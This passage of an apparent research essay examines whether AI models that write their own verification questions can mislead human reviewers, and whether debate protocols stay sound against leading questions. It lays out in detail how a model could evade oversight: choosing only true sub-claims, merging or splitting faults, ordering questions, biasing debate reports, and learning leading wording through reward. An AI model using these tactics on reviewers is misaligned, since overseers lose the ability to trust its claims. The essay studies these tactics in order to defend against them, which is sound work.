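Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested splitting the question as a remedy. Their method replaces the Oscar question with three: whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so, whether a Bollywood film won it, and which film that was. For the insulin program, the reviewer would first answer "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" and would see the question about the group's size only after answering "yes".

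Several results suggest that people make fewer errors when a question asks about an assumption directly instead of building it in. In Loftus's school-bus experiment, direct questions led to about half as many false reports a week later as questions that presupposed the object. Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements for people to judge true or false, with the doubtful name at the start, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Errors fell from 52.3% to 26.5%, although the two figures come from separate experiments with different formats. Speckmann and Unkelbach's online participants supplied the correct name or term 73% of the time when asked about it directly, but the same people had rejected only about a third of the questions that assumed the wrong one.

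None of these experiments gave people a document or tested the two-step sequence. The order of the questions probably matters. Loftus's students got the direct question about the barn a week after the question that presupposed one, and by then 17.3% of them remembered a barn.

Removing presuppositions from verification questions helps AI verifiers only slightly. Roy Dipta and Ferraro found that breaking claims into questions raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average across nine combinations of dataset and instructions. Removing the presuppositions added about a quarter of a point more, and it lowered accuracy in two of the nine cases. They did not check by hand that the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. Their verifiers also read the original claim and the evidence, so a bad question could mislead them less than it would a person who sees little else.

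Splitting every question would also multiply the reviewer's work, and the splitting could go on indefinitely. Even "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" presupposes that there were tests. It is sensible to stop at things the reviewer can see, such as the patient list. Someone also has to find the presuppositions, and if whoever wrote the misleading question does this, they may leave out the important one.

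### Letting people reject the question

The other remedy is to add an answer such as "The question assumes something false". The experiments of Speckmann and Unkelbach suggest that such an option would catch only some of the errors, since people still have to notice a problem before they can report it. Every question included this option, and the instructions told participants that some questions were impossible to answer. In the online experiment, they chose it for about a third of the distorted questions and 2% of the sound ones. In the last student experiment, which used the same wording, they chose it for 47% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones.

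Overseers can make better use of the reviewers who notice a false assumption by changing how they combine the answers. Suppose that five reviewers each have a one-in-three chance of rejecting a faulty question, independently of the others. A majority would reject it only 21% of the time, but at least one reviewer would do so 87% of the time. If overseers re-examine a question whenever a single reviewer rejects it, they will catch most of the faulty ones. They will also re-examine about one sound question in ten at the online participants' rate of false alarms, and more than four in ten at the students' rate. Real reviewers would catch fewer faulty questions, since a near miss that deceives one of them is likely to deceive the others.

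If overseers drop a question after someone rejects it, a model could protect its weakest sub-claim by writing an unanswerable question about it. The sub-claim should instead count as unverified until someone has answered a sound question about it.

Some false assumptions lie in how a problem is divided into questions rather than in any single question. *XYBench* (2026) tests how language models respond to requests that rest on mistaken beliefs about how to break a problem down. Checking individual statements for truth cannot reveal these beliefs. For example, the ten insulin sub-claims might cover kidney disease, old age and illness separately. This division rests on the assumption that a program that is safe in each case is also safe for an elderly patient with failing kidneys and a fever. A reviewer could ask about every presupposition first, and be free to reject any question, without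 ever coming across that assumption.

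## Can a model sway the verdict by choosing what to ask?

A model that chooses the questions can get a false claim accepted even if every question is neutral and every answer is true. Suppose three of the ten insulin sub-claims are false instead of one. The tests left out patients with kidney disease, the program misreads blood sugar meters that use a different unit, and no alarm sounds when blood sugar falls overnight. The reviewers have time for four questions. If the model picks all four from the seven true sub-claims, the reviewers correctly answer "yes" each time and the program passes.

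Picking the four at random would usually prevent this. There are 210 ways to choose four sub-claims from ten, and 35 of them contain only true ones. The chance of missing all three false sub-claims is therefore

C(7,4) / C(10,4) = 35/210 = 1/6,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Reviewers who know that the model chose the questions should learn very little from the answers. The model needed only four true sub-claims to get this result, so reviewers can conclude that at least four of the ten are true, but they can't tell whether the other six are. The same answers to randomly drawn questions would be much better evidence, because if three of the ten sub-claims were false, a random draw would produce at least one "no" five times out of six.

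### How people judge selected evidence

People make some allowance for selective evidence, but not enough. In an experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, 2026), one participant, the sender, saw a hidden value and several imperfect clues to it. The sender could show another participant, the receiver, one clue in some versions and up to three in others, but could not fake any. The receiver then guessed the value. Senders gained from high guesses whatever the true value was, so most showed their most favorable clues. When senders had 10 or 50 clues to choose from, receivers trusted the same evidence less, but still guessed too high.

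The receivers always knew how many clues the sender had. A reviewer who sees four questions may not know whether the model chose from ten sub-claims or fifty, and may adjust even less for that selection than the receivers did. Overseers can at least tell reviewers how many sub-claims there are and who picked the questions.

People may also fail to draw conclusions from what they aren't told. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious, but it did not.

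Requiring the model to submit a fixed number of sub-claims would not help much. Farina and colleagues make the same point about rules that require senders to disclose a fixed number of clues. A sender with fifty clues can nearly always find three good ones, and the model can likewise find four true sub-claims.

### Merging and splitting sub-claims

If the overseers require questions about all ten sub-claims, an author can still avoid a "no" by combining a false sub-claim with a true one in one question. The correct answer to "Do the tests include patients with kidney or liver disease?" is "yes" if the tests include only liver patients. If the question says "and" instead of "or", the correct answer is "no", but a reviewer who finds the liver patients first may stop looking and answer "yes". A question about an overall percentage can also hide a false sub-claim. If 3% of the simulated patients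 use the meter that the program misreads, all of that 3% could leave the safe range, and the correct answer to "Do at least 95% of patients stay in the safe range?" could still be "yes".

An author can also split a serious problem into parts that look harmless. For example, suppose twenty clinics tried the program, and the overseers would reject it if there were more than ten severe overdoses in total. The author asks about each clinic, "Did this clinic report more than one severe overdose?" If every clinic reported exactly one, the reviewers correctly answer "no" twenty times, and nobody sees the total of twenty.

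Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. Suppose the program passed its safety tests in March and the developers rewrote the dosing code in May. The correct answer to both "Has the program passed its safety tests?" and "Is the new dosing code in use?" is "yes", but nobody has tested the new code.

Automated fact-checkers have the same weakness. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and used a language model to retell the same events in a misleading order. FactScore, a method that breaks a text into single facts and checks each one, did no better than chance at telling the accurate summaries from the misleading ones. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, was given each summary whole and did best of the existing methods, but it scored only 64 on a scale where 50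 is chance and 100 is perfect. The experiment did not test people, but a person who saw only the single facts could not notice the changed order either.

Language models that read selected true statements also draw false conclusions from them. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found this in most of the 14 models they tested, and a majority vote did not solve the problem.

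### Who draws up the list

Random sampling stops the model from choosing which questions on a list are asked, but it does not help if the model wrote the list. The table shows the chance that four random draws miss every false sub-claim when the model describes the same insulin program in different ways.

| How the model writes the list | Items | False items | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
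| Ten separate sub-claims | 10 | 3 | 17% |
| Merges the three false ones into one | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| Splits each true one into four | 31 | 3 | 65% |
| Does both | 29 | 1 | 86% |
| Leaves the false ones out | 7 | 0 | 100% |

The overseers draw fairly in every row, and the figures assume that reviewers always answer correctly.

Overseers can limit this by setting ten topics themselves and randomly drawing topics instead of questions. A draw of four topics then misses all three faults one time in six, however many questions the model writes about the other seven topics. But the reviewers have to ask every question under each topic they draw. If they ask only one question per topic, picked at random, the model can add three harmless questions to the one that tests each false sub-claim, and the chance of missing all three faults rises to 72%.

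### How earlier questions affect later answers

A model that cannot choose the questions may still be able to choose their order. In the 1948 version of the experiment on communist reporters, asking about American reporters first raised the share of Americans who would let communist reporters into the country from 37% to 73%.

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated two other experiments on question order with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In one, people said whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. In the original American study, 61% said yes when this question came first, compared with 48% when it followed a question about a serious birth defect. Support was also lower when the birth defect question came first in 13 of the 14 new samples, by 3 to 21 points, although one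 drop could be chance. There was no clear change in Japan.

One explanation is contrast, where a weaker reason for abortion seems even weaker after a very strong one. If so, an author could make a moderate fault in the insulin program look minor by asking about a terrible one first. But Stark and colleagues also found the effect in countries where people supported abortion about equally in both cases, which contrast does not explain. More educated people were just as susceptible, so choosing well-educated reviewers may not help.

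Order effects can also be hard to predict. Pew Research Center's *question order*, a guide for survey writers, describes a 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. This rose to 88% when they had just answered a question about President Bush's performance. Yet according to the guide, people who have just answered a question about a specific matter often leave it out of a general rating to avoid repeating themselves. A reviewer who has just reported the missing kidney patients might therefore judge the testing "adequate overall" by thinking only about the rest of it. Overseers might not foresee which effect will occur, but a model that can predict people's answers could try many orders and keep the most favourable.

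These are all questions of opinion, and the order should matter much less when a reviewer only has to look something up in a short list. Shuffling the questions separately for each reviewer is an easy precaution. Earlier questions may still affect later answers, but the model no longer controls the order.

### Steering without changing the verdict

A model can lead reviewers to the right verdict and still influence what else they believe. Holland and colleagues separate a debater's task objective, winning the debate, from a latent objective, some other effect on the judge. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, although the judge does not have to decide what caused the damage. In the insulin case, a model could correctly argue that the program is unsafe and choose examples that make the test team look at fault.

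In the formal version, the debaters go through a long computation step by step. At each step, the first debater reports the probability that the result is 1, and an opponent can challenge the report if it is too far off. The first debater also knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. It raises every report by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowers it by Δ if the answer is no. Holland and colleagues prove that if

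Δ < 1/(16d),

this changes the debate's outcome very little. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself supports the claim. Here d is a number, at least 150, that is larger when the final result depends more heavily on single steps.

The information the debate record reveals about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it levels off. Each report reveals almost nothing, and although the total can be substantial, it builds up slowly. Even when d is 150, Δ has to be below 1/2400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees only a very small amount of disclosure in a short review.

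The paper is theoretical and has no human subjects, and a judge may not notice or believe everything the record implies. The debater in these proofs also adjusts numbers and does not choose questions. Another example in the paper is closer to choosing questions. Suppose the insulin program has four faulty lines, three in one file and one in another, and a model has to find one. A random search will find a line in the worse file three times out of four, so even a single correct answer is some evidence of where most of the faults are. A model that controls where the search looks can change those odds without giving a wrong answer.

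As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a whole run of reports as well as a single one. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, while a constant bias adds up. Over a run of W rounds, the check can detect a bias of 1/(d√W). When the claim is true, an unbiased debater still wins at least three-fifths of the time, and a debater with that bias wins at most 1 time in 150.

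The check requires much more work from the verifier. Detecting a bias of 1/2400 with d = 150 takes a run of 256 rounds, and the proof requires more than 40 million answers from the human oracle for each step in the run that depends on human judgment. A practical version would need far fewer answers. Overseers could still use the basic idea by looking for a consistent slant across many questions, since each question may look acceptable by itself.

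### Random draws, required topics and opponents

Random sampling works well when many sub-claims are false, but poorly when only one is. If one of ten sub-claims is false, four different questions chosen at random miss it 60% of the time. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer has to allow for a single false sub-claim, and each question is drawn from the full list, so questions can repeat. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake then needs 29 passed checks on a ten-item list to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, so it would be quicker to ask all ten questions once. A list of 1,000 items requires 2,995 passed checks.

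Sampling does not protect reviewers from leading questions either. If wording causes them to miss a false sub-claim four times in ten, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that four random questions expose none of the three faults rises from 17% to 42%.

Reviewers can mix follow-up questions with random sampling and still keep the benefits of sampling. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as the reviewer fixes the chance of a random draw before each round. If that chance is one-half on the ten-item list, a round catches a false claim at least 5% of the time instead of 10%, even if the follow-up questions catch nothing. This guarantee holds even when the model's answers influence which follow-up questions the reviewer asks, but the review needs about twice as many rounds.

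A required list of topics is better for known hazards. If a medical regulator requires a question about kidney disease, the model cannot replace it with an easier one. The requirement should specify the fact to check, such as whether the tests included kidney patients. If it gives only the topic, the model could ask whether the manual mentions kidney disease. Even a precise list will miss hazards that its writers did not foresee, such as the meter that uses a different unit.

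An opposing model could find those. If it has information about the meter, one question is enough to expose the fault, whereas one question drawn at random from the original ten would miss all three faults 70% of the time. The opposing model must be free to add questions, because otherwise the model under scrutiny can keep a false sub-claim from being checked by leaving it off the list.

Some evidence from experiments with people favours having an opponent. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which judges either questioned a single adviser or followed a debate between two. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser than with the debate when researchers assigned that adviser the wrong answer half the time. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, many of the errors people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

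But an opponent also chooses questions, and if one "no" is enough to reject the claim, it can look for the true sub-claim that reviewers are most likely to get wrong. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of true sub-claims on average but 30% of the hardest ones (invented figures), an opponent who picks one of the hardest makes a safe program six times as likely to fail on that question as on an average one. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* reaches a related conclusion about courts. In its theoretical model, two opposed parties choose which evidence to disclose, and allowing cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

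As a safeguard, reviewers could recheck any "no" to an opponent's question before they reject the claim. Overseers could also let the opponent choose two of the four questions and draw the other two at random. If the opponent has identified any of the three faults, it can target that fault with its questions. Otherwise, the two random questions still have a 53% chance of finding at least one fault, provided the model under scrutiny did not write the list they are drawn from. Overseers can log the unasked questions and return to them later.

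## Would a trained model come to write leading questions?

A model that writes its own verification questions and earns reward when people answer "yes" would probably learn to write leading ones, even if nobody intended it. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and leading wording would earn more than neutral wording if it gets more "yes" answers. However, the evidence is indirect. One group of researchers has trained a model on answers to its own questions, but they did not report checking for leading wording. The studies that have looked for leading questions from AI systems used models that had not been trained on the answers.

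### How training could favour leading wording

Suppose the model under scrutiny writes ten verification questions for each insulin program it produces. It usually words them neutrally, but one time in a hundred it writes the whole set in the style of "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" Developers keep the sets whose programs passed review and train the model to write more like them. If leading sets pass at a rate a and neutral sets at a rate b, and the model copies the surviving mixture exactly, then after each round

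new ratio of leading to neutral = old ratio × a/b.

Suppose that each program has ten sub-claims, one of them false, and passes only if people answer "yes" to all ten. Suppose also that they mistakenly answer "yes" to the false one 14% of the time with neutral wording and 32% with leading wording, the rates from the broken-glass experiment. For each true sub-claim, they correctly answer "yes" 95% of the time with neutral wording and 98% with leading wording (these two figures are invented). Programs then pass about 9% of the time with neutral questions and 27% with leading ones, so a/b is about 3. After five rounds, the share of leading sets has grown from 1% to 72%.

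Training can favor leading questions even if the model can't detect which sub-claim is false, or that its programs have faults at all. If all ten sub-claims were true, leading questions would still prevent some mistaken "no" answers, and leading sets would become the majority after 15 rounds. A model could therefore learn to write leading questions about sound programs and keep writing them when a program is faulty.

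The model would earn even more reward by choosing which questions to ask than by choosing how to phrase them. If it leaves out the question about the false sub-claim and asks the other nine neutrally, the program passes 63% of the time. The model can learn to do this without detecting the fault, because kidney questions that people often answer "no" will be rare in the sets that pass.

Most training methods also make better-rewarded outputs more likely, though they adjust a model gradually instead of copying the winners. An opposing model would be under the same pressure in the other direction.

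### What would make the argument fail

Training can encourage leading questions only if the reward depends on people's answers. Developers could reward the model when reviewers reach the correct verdict on old cases in which experts have since established the facts, so that a mistaken "yes" earns nothing. This would remove the incentive to steer reviewers toward wrong answers, but a model that can already determine the correct verdict could still earn more by hinting at it. The reviewers would then be right in training for as long as the model was right, but their answers would no longer be an independent check.

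For training to favour leading questions, their wording must also change the answers reviewers give during training. Wording should have little effect when reviewers can find the fact in a short list. Because human answers are expensive, developers may use another model as the reviewer. Training would then favour wording that sways that model, which may differ from the wording that sways people.

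For training to produce leading questions, the model has to be able to predict, at least roughly, which answer will be rewarded. This is easy when "yes" always supports the claim. If "no" supported it just as often and the model could not predict which answer would help, steering people toward "yes" would lose about as much reward as it gained. But a model that has written both the claim and the questions can usually predict which answer supports the claim.

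Training can only reinforce wording the model sometimes produces. If developers set the wording of every question in advance, training can't make it more leading, though the model may still influence which questions people see.

Finally, a penalty could outweigh the gain. Suppose that overseers reject any program whose questions they recognise as leading, and that they recognise a share s of the leading sets. Leading sets then pass at the rate a(1 − s), which is lower than b only if

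s > 1 − b/a.

With the figures above, overseers would have to catch 67% of leading sets when one sub-claim is false, and 27% when all ten are true. Catching fewer would slow the trend without reversing it. Even if overseers met the threshold on average, the kinds of leading questions they rarely caught would still succeed more often than neutral ones.

### Scalable Interactive Oversight

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest existing system, which helps people without technical training describe a website they want an AI model to build. A model writes the questions, the user answers by choosing from a short list, and the answers can serve as a training reward. Unlike verification questions, these are about what the user wants and come before the work begins.

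The model first divides the project into a tree with five main branches, such as core functions and business rules. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user may answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model then summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. Once the questions have covered every branch, a model writes a requirements document for the website.

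To test the method, Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements documents based on 37 real websites and treated each as the user's hidden wishes. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played the user. Another model then measured alignment, the share of the hidden requirements that the final document met. The reported 54% improvement is the largest of three relative gains:

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions | Gain over conversation |
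|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |

Gemini's 54% gain looks more impressive than it is because ordinary conversation did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the gain was 19%. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from some of the documents. A model judge scored the websites 0.656 with the tree of questions and 0.338 without any questions. But human judges, who scored only the sites that worked, gave 0.520 and 0.453.

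### What the training rewarded

None of the gains in the table came from training the question author on users' answers. Zhou and colleagues did that in a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and simulated users. In one version, the only reward was

reward = −(number of "don't care" answers) / (number of answers).

A model that asked ten questions and got three "don't care" answers would score −0.3. The reward was the same whichever option the user chose, so the model gained nothing by steering users towards one option over another. The argument about leading questions assumes that the reward depends on the user's answer, so it doesn't apply here, at least to the choice between options.

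The model earned more reward when it got users to choose something. It could do this honestly, by asking about things they cared about, or with a leading question. For example, "Which payment method matters most to you?" presupposes that one of them matters and makes "don't care" seem out of place. Zhou and colleagues report no check for leading questions, so we can't tell from their results how much each approach contributed.

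The alignment scores suggest that at least some of the improvement was honest. In the two branches used for training, alignment rose from 0.606 to 0.628 and from 0.554 to 0.590. If the model had only learned to discourage "don't care", there would be little reason to expect better documents. In the three other branches, average alignment fell from 0.500 to 0.487, but it rose from 0.606 to 0.614 when GPT-5 managed the tree and wrote the documents. These changes are too small to be strong evidence of whether the training carried over.

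Adding a reward for documents that matched the hidden requirements produced better results, with 0.645 and 0.595 in the two training branches. The researchers knew what the user wanted because they had written it down, but overseers of a new insulin program have no such record to check against.

Training with simulated users could understate how much a model would gain from asking real people leading questions. DeepSeek-R1 played the simulated users, with instructions to answer "don't care" firmly whenever a question went beyond its document. GPT-5 and Claude models could not play the role because they failed to give "don't care" and "don't know" answers. A real person may be less firm, and more willing to pick an option because the wording implies that they should.

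In one example with a real user, GPT-5 used wording that would be worrying in a verification question. A hired non-expert was answering its questions about a tool for monitoring slow websites and said they did not understand one set. GPT-5 simplified the questions, marked one option in each as "recommended", and invited the user to accept the recommendations if unsure. The user accepted two of the three. GPT-5 described one recommended option as giving early warnings "without excessive noise" and an alternative as "earlier but noisier". GPT-5 had not been through the reward training, so it did not learn this wording from users' answers in the experiment.

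Recommendations are useful to someone planning a website, but if a question about the insulin tests offered "Yes, the testing was adequate (recommended)", a reviewer who did not understand the test log might accept the model's verdict. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method could amplify early misunderstandings of what the user wants, and they do not intend it for safety-critical work.

### Can a model predict what people will answer?

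A model that can predict people's answers could choose effective wording without having to discover it by trial and error in training. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar ability when they checked how well their simulated users matched people. They gave human annotators 272 unfinished dialogues, along with the user's hidden wishes, and asked them to answer the next question. The annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time, and a model trained to simulate users did so 71% of the time.

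So a model can predict many multiple-choice answers if it knows what the person wants. The test did not measure whether it could also predict how rewording a question would change the answers, which it would need to do to plan a leading question. Training on human answers can produce leading questions without this ability, provided the model produces different wordings and the reward favours the ones that work.

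### Leading questions from AI interviewers

Studies of AI interviewers can show whether models write leading questions before anyone rewards them for the answers. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews by GPT-4 Turbo, since superseded, with six by university students. The model and the students used the same questions about politics, and the researchers instructed the model not to guide or suggest answers. Two research assistants then checked every interviewer turn against the guidelines.

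The model averaged 72 violations per interview and the students averaged 64. But the students committed 75% of the violations that involved suggesting answers, while the model committed 67% of those that involved passing judgment on what people said. The model's judgments were usually praise, such as calling someone's definition of politics "quite insightful". Praise comes after an answer, so it can't lead that answer, but it may affect later ones, much as GPT-4's feedback did in Chan and colleagues' false-memory experiment.

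The study included few interviews, and its student interviewers had just had a ten-minute introduction to the rules, so it can't establish that models lead respondents less than people do. It does show that a model can make suggestions even when its instructions forbid them, and training could reinforce that behaviour. Wuttke and colleagues also found that the model often failed to ask follow-up questions, although it had asked them in earlier tests, and they warn that small changes to instructions can have unintended effects. An instruction to stay neutral is therefore a weak safeguard, particularly if training rewards leading questions.

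There is little evidence for a more worrying claim, that AI phone agents carry an elevated risk of leading questions. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) make this claim in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, citing Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney (2025), *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, but the main text of the cited paper reports no such finding. In that study, eight participants answered 33 questions taken from an existing COVID-19 survey, and the researchers measured how accurately the system recorded the answers. Kaiyrbekov and colleagues even suggest that AI agents could reduce interviewer bias.

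Counts like those of Wuttke and colleagues are unusual because, according to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), studies have largely evaluated AI interviewing by its output, such as how informative people's answers are. A leading question can do well on that measure because a long, detailed answer may still repeat what the question suggested. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) found the evidence on the quality of AI follow-up questions inconclusive. In *AInterviewer*, which describes a platform for AI-led interviews, Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have not yet agreed on what to evaluate.

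### Leading wording in AI-written questionnaires

For written questionnaires, there are ratings of bias instead of counts. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), Adhikari, Weber and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write statements about trust in government for people to agree or disagree with. The model then tested the statements on 50 imaginary respondents and revised ten of the statements. Its instructions for this step included looking for leading and biased wording.

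The revisions did not make the statements less biased. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more biased or leading, 13 experts rated the original statements 2.83 and the revised ones 3.13. The 238 other participants saw almost no difference, with ratings of 3.50 and 3.48. One revision changed a statement that Congress acts in citizens' best interests into one that it "consistently prioritizes" those interests "over political agendas". The new version is more specific, but it also adds a flattering contrast.

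An agree-or-disagree statement always takes a side, so some of the perceived bias may come from the format. Participants also did not rate comparable human-written statements. In a second study, Adhikari and colleagues had the model adapt a human-written American survey on climate change for South Africa. A group of 118 South Africans rated the original questions 2.58 for bias and the adapted ones 2.51, a difference that could be due to chance.

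These results give little reason to think that models write more leading questions than people do when the models aren't rewarded for the answers. They are weaker evidence about how a model behaves after training. In the insulin example, leading questions started at 1% and still took over within five rounds, so a low starting rate delays the problem but doesn't prevent it.

### Testing the argument directly

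Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the researchers who studied interviews and questionnaires rewarded a model for real people's "yes" answers and then counted its leading questions. Researchers could do this with two copies of the same model, rewarding one whenever people accepted its claims and the other only when people accepted claims that were true. Coders who did not know which copy wrote each question would then check for leading wording, false presuppositions and missing topics. Both copies might learn to lead, since leading people to accept a true claim would also earn reward, so the coders would also need to check questions the model wrote before training.

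If leading questions rose from 5% to 15%, about 140 questions from before training and 140 from after would usually be enough to detect the change. A model would need far more human answers to learn to write them, especially if the wording effect was small. Reliably telling a 32% rate of mistaken "yes" answers from a 14% rate takes about 80 answers to each wording, while telling 92% from 90% takes about 3,200. A model may therefore get too few answers to learn which wording works when reviewers have clear evidence, and it would learn fastest on long documents and questions of judgment.

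## Do the guarantees of AI debate survive leading questions?

The mathematical proofs about debate still hold when questions are leading, but they are less useful. The proofs show that a short debate reaches the verdict that people would have reached by answering every question in a much longer review. If the wording of those questions misleads people, the debate reproduces their mistake.

### People as a function of the question text

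Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It is doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computing, and people answer far fewer questions than a full review would require. In the simplest version, the human oracle is a function

O: question text → yes or no,

so the same text always gets the same answer. Since real people disagree, a second version makes the answer random. Each text has a fixed probability of getting a "yes", and every time someone asks, the answer is a new and independent draw.

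In both versions, the wording is part of the input. "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" and "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" are different texts, and nothing in the model requires them to get the same answer. Suppose the tests left out kidney patients, and 14% of reviewers mistakenly say yes to the neutral question and 19% to the leading one (invented figures). Both percentages count as correct descriptions of the oracle. The model doesn't represent which patients the tests included, so 19% doesn't count as a larger error than 14%.

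Brown-Cohen and colleagues model people this way to cover tasks such as drafting a contract, where correctness depends on human judgment and has no mathematical definition. They prove that a debate with very little human input can replace a review in which people examine every step, so the guarantee is only as good as that review.

The model also leaves out some effects that psychologists have measured. The oracle has no memory, so an earlier question can't influence its answer to a later one, as it did in the broken-glass experiment. The oracle also has to answer yes or no, so it can't reject a question that presupposes something false.

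### Who writes the text that people read

In basic doubly-efficient debate, the questions come from a procedure that the overseers fix beforehand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to collect the studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that meet certain conditions, and combine the results with a named statistical method. One model carries out the plan, an opponent can challenge any step, and people answer questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

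If the plan specified the exact sentence that people read, the opponent could point out an added "don't they?" and the verifier would only have to compare the sentence with the plan. But a plan in ordinary language rarely settles the wording. An instruction to exclude flawed studies could become "Does this study have a clear flaw?" or "Is there really a clear flaw in this careful trial?" The model also selects the passages from each study that explain its decision.

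In another version, the model writes the plan as well. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and the model supplies a plan and a step-by-step justification of it. Computer scientists call such a supporting text a witness. People now check sentences that the model under scrutiny wrote, and the theorem covers this case only if people are hard enough to mislead. When the claim is false, every possible witness w up to the permitted length must satisfy

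probability that the full review accepts w < 1/3.

"Every possible witness" includes the most misleading justification anyone could write. If some leading text would get a false claim through the full review half the time, the theorem does not apply. Overseers would need to know that no wording can mislead people this often before they could rely on the theorem, and whether any wording can is in doubt.

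Recursive debate gives the first debater even more control over the text. The debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, then breaks one of those into smaller ones, and so on until one is simple enough for a person to judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this debater the prover. Its opponent, the estimator, writes no sub-claims and only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim to break down and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

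At the end, the protocol reruns the prover, without showing it the earlier debate, to produce the text that a person judges. This prevents the prover from tailoring the final wording to the course of the debate, but it would not prevent leading wording that the prover has learned to use everywhere.

The estimator has no incentive to object to a leading question either. In the last round,

prover's reward = s × (answer − p),

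where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p is the estimator's probability. The prover chooses s, which is 1 if it claims that p is too low, −1 if it claims that p is too high, and 0 if it accepts p. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it does best by predicting what people will say. If it recognises that "don't they?" will raise the share of "yes" answers from 14% to 19%, its best choice is p = 0.19. It earns nothing for pointing out that the wording caused the difference.

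### Asking the same question again

Holland and colleagues based their formal debate on the stochastic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the version of doubly-efficient debate for random answers. The protocol includes a check on what the first debater says about people. Suppose that the debater claims a full review would accept the insulin program with a probability of at least two-thirds. At each step that needs human judgment, the protocol works as follows:

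1. The first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point, so neither controls the result. This number decides whether the debate continues as if the person had said yes or no.
3. The opponent may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability.
4. If it does, the verifier puts the same question to people r times. The first debater loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.

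If the opponent never stops the debate, the last step of the procedure gives the verdict. The numbers d and r are

d = 150K (rounded up) and r = 192 d² ln 100.

K limits how strongly the verdict depends on the answers. If the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the full review accepts the claim changes by less than Kδ. With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or one-sixth of a percentage point. The proof allows so little random error that the verifier needs about 20 million answers to measure a probability that precisely, which is more than any overseer could collect.

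Now suppose the question about kidney patients ends in "don't they?" and the first debater correctly states that 19% of people will say yes. With neutral wording, 14% would say yes, so the leading wording adds five points, which is thirty times the tolerance. The opponent can't win by disputing the figure, because the verifier asks people the leading question 20 million times and about 19% of the answers are "yes". An honest opponent would not even stop the debate, since it checks the figure by sampling answers to the same text.

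The result of the check has three parts:

share of "yes" answers = neutral rate + wording effect + random error.

Collecting more answers reduces only the random error. With 20 million answers, the random error is typically about 0.009 percentage points, but the wording effect is still five points. To detect the wording effect, the verifier would have to ask the question in different words, which is not part of the protocol.

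A small wording effect may not change the verdict, however. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against an honest opponent, a false claim wins with a probability of at most 2/5. If leading wording changes the probability of "yes" by at most δ on every question, the same reasoning gives a limit of

2/5 + Kδ.

As long as this is below one-half, overseers can repeat the whole debate and take the majority verdict. With K = 1, they could tolerate a wording effect of just under ten points. They could therefore tolerate the five-point effect, but not the 18-point difference in the broken-glass experiment.

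The insulin claim is more fragile because it fails if any of its ten sub-claims fails. If the review asks one person about each sub-claim, small changes in the ten answers can add up, so K is about 10. Overseers could then tolerate a wording effect of only about one point, and a single dispute would require about two billion answers.

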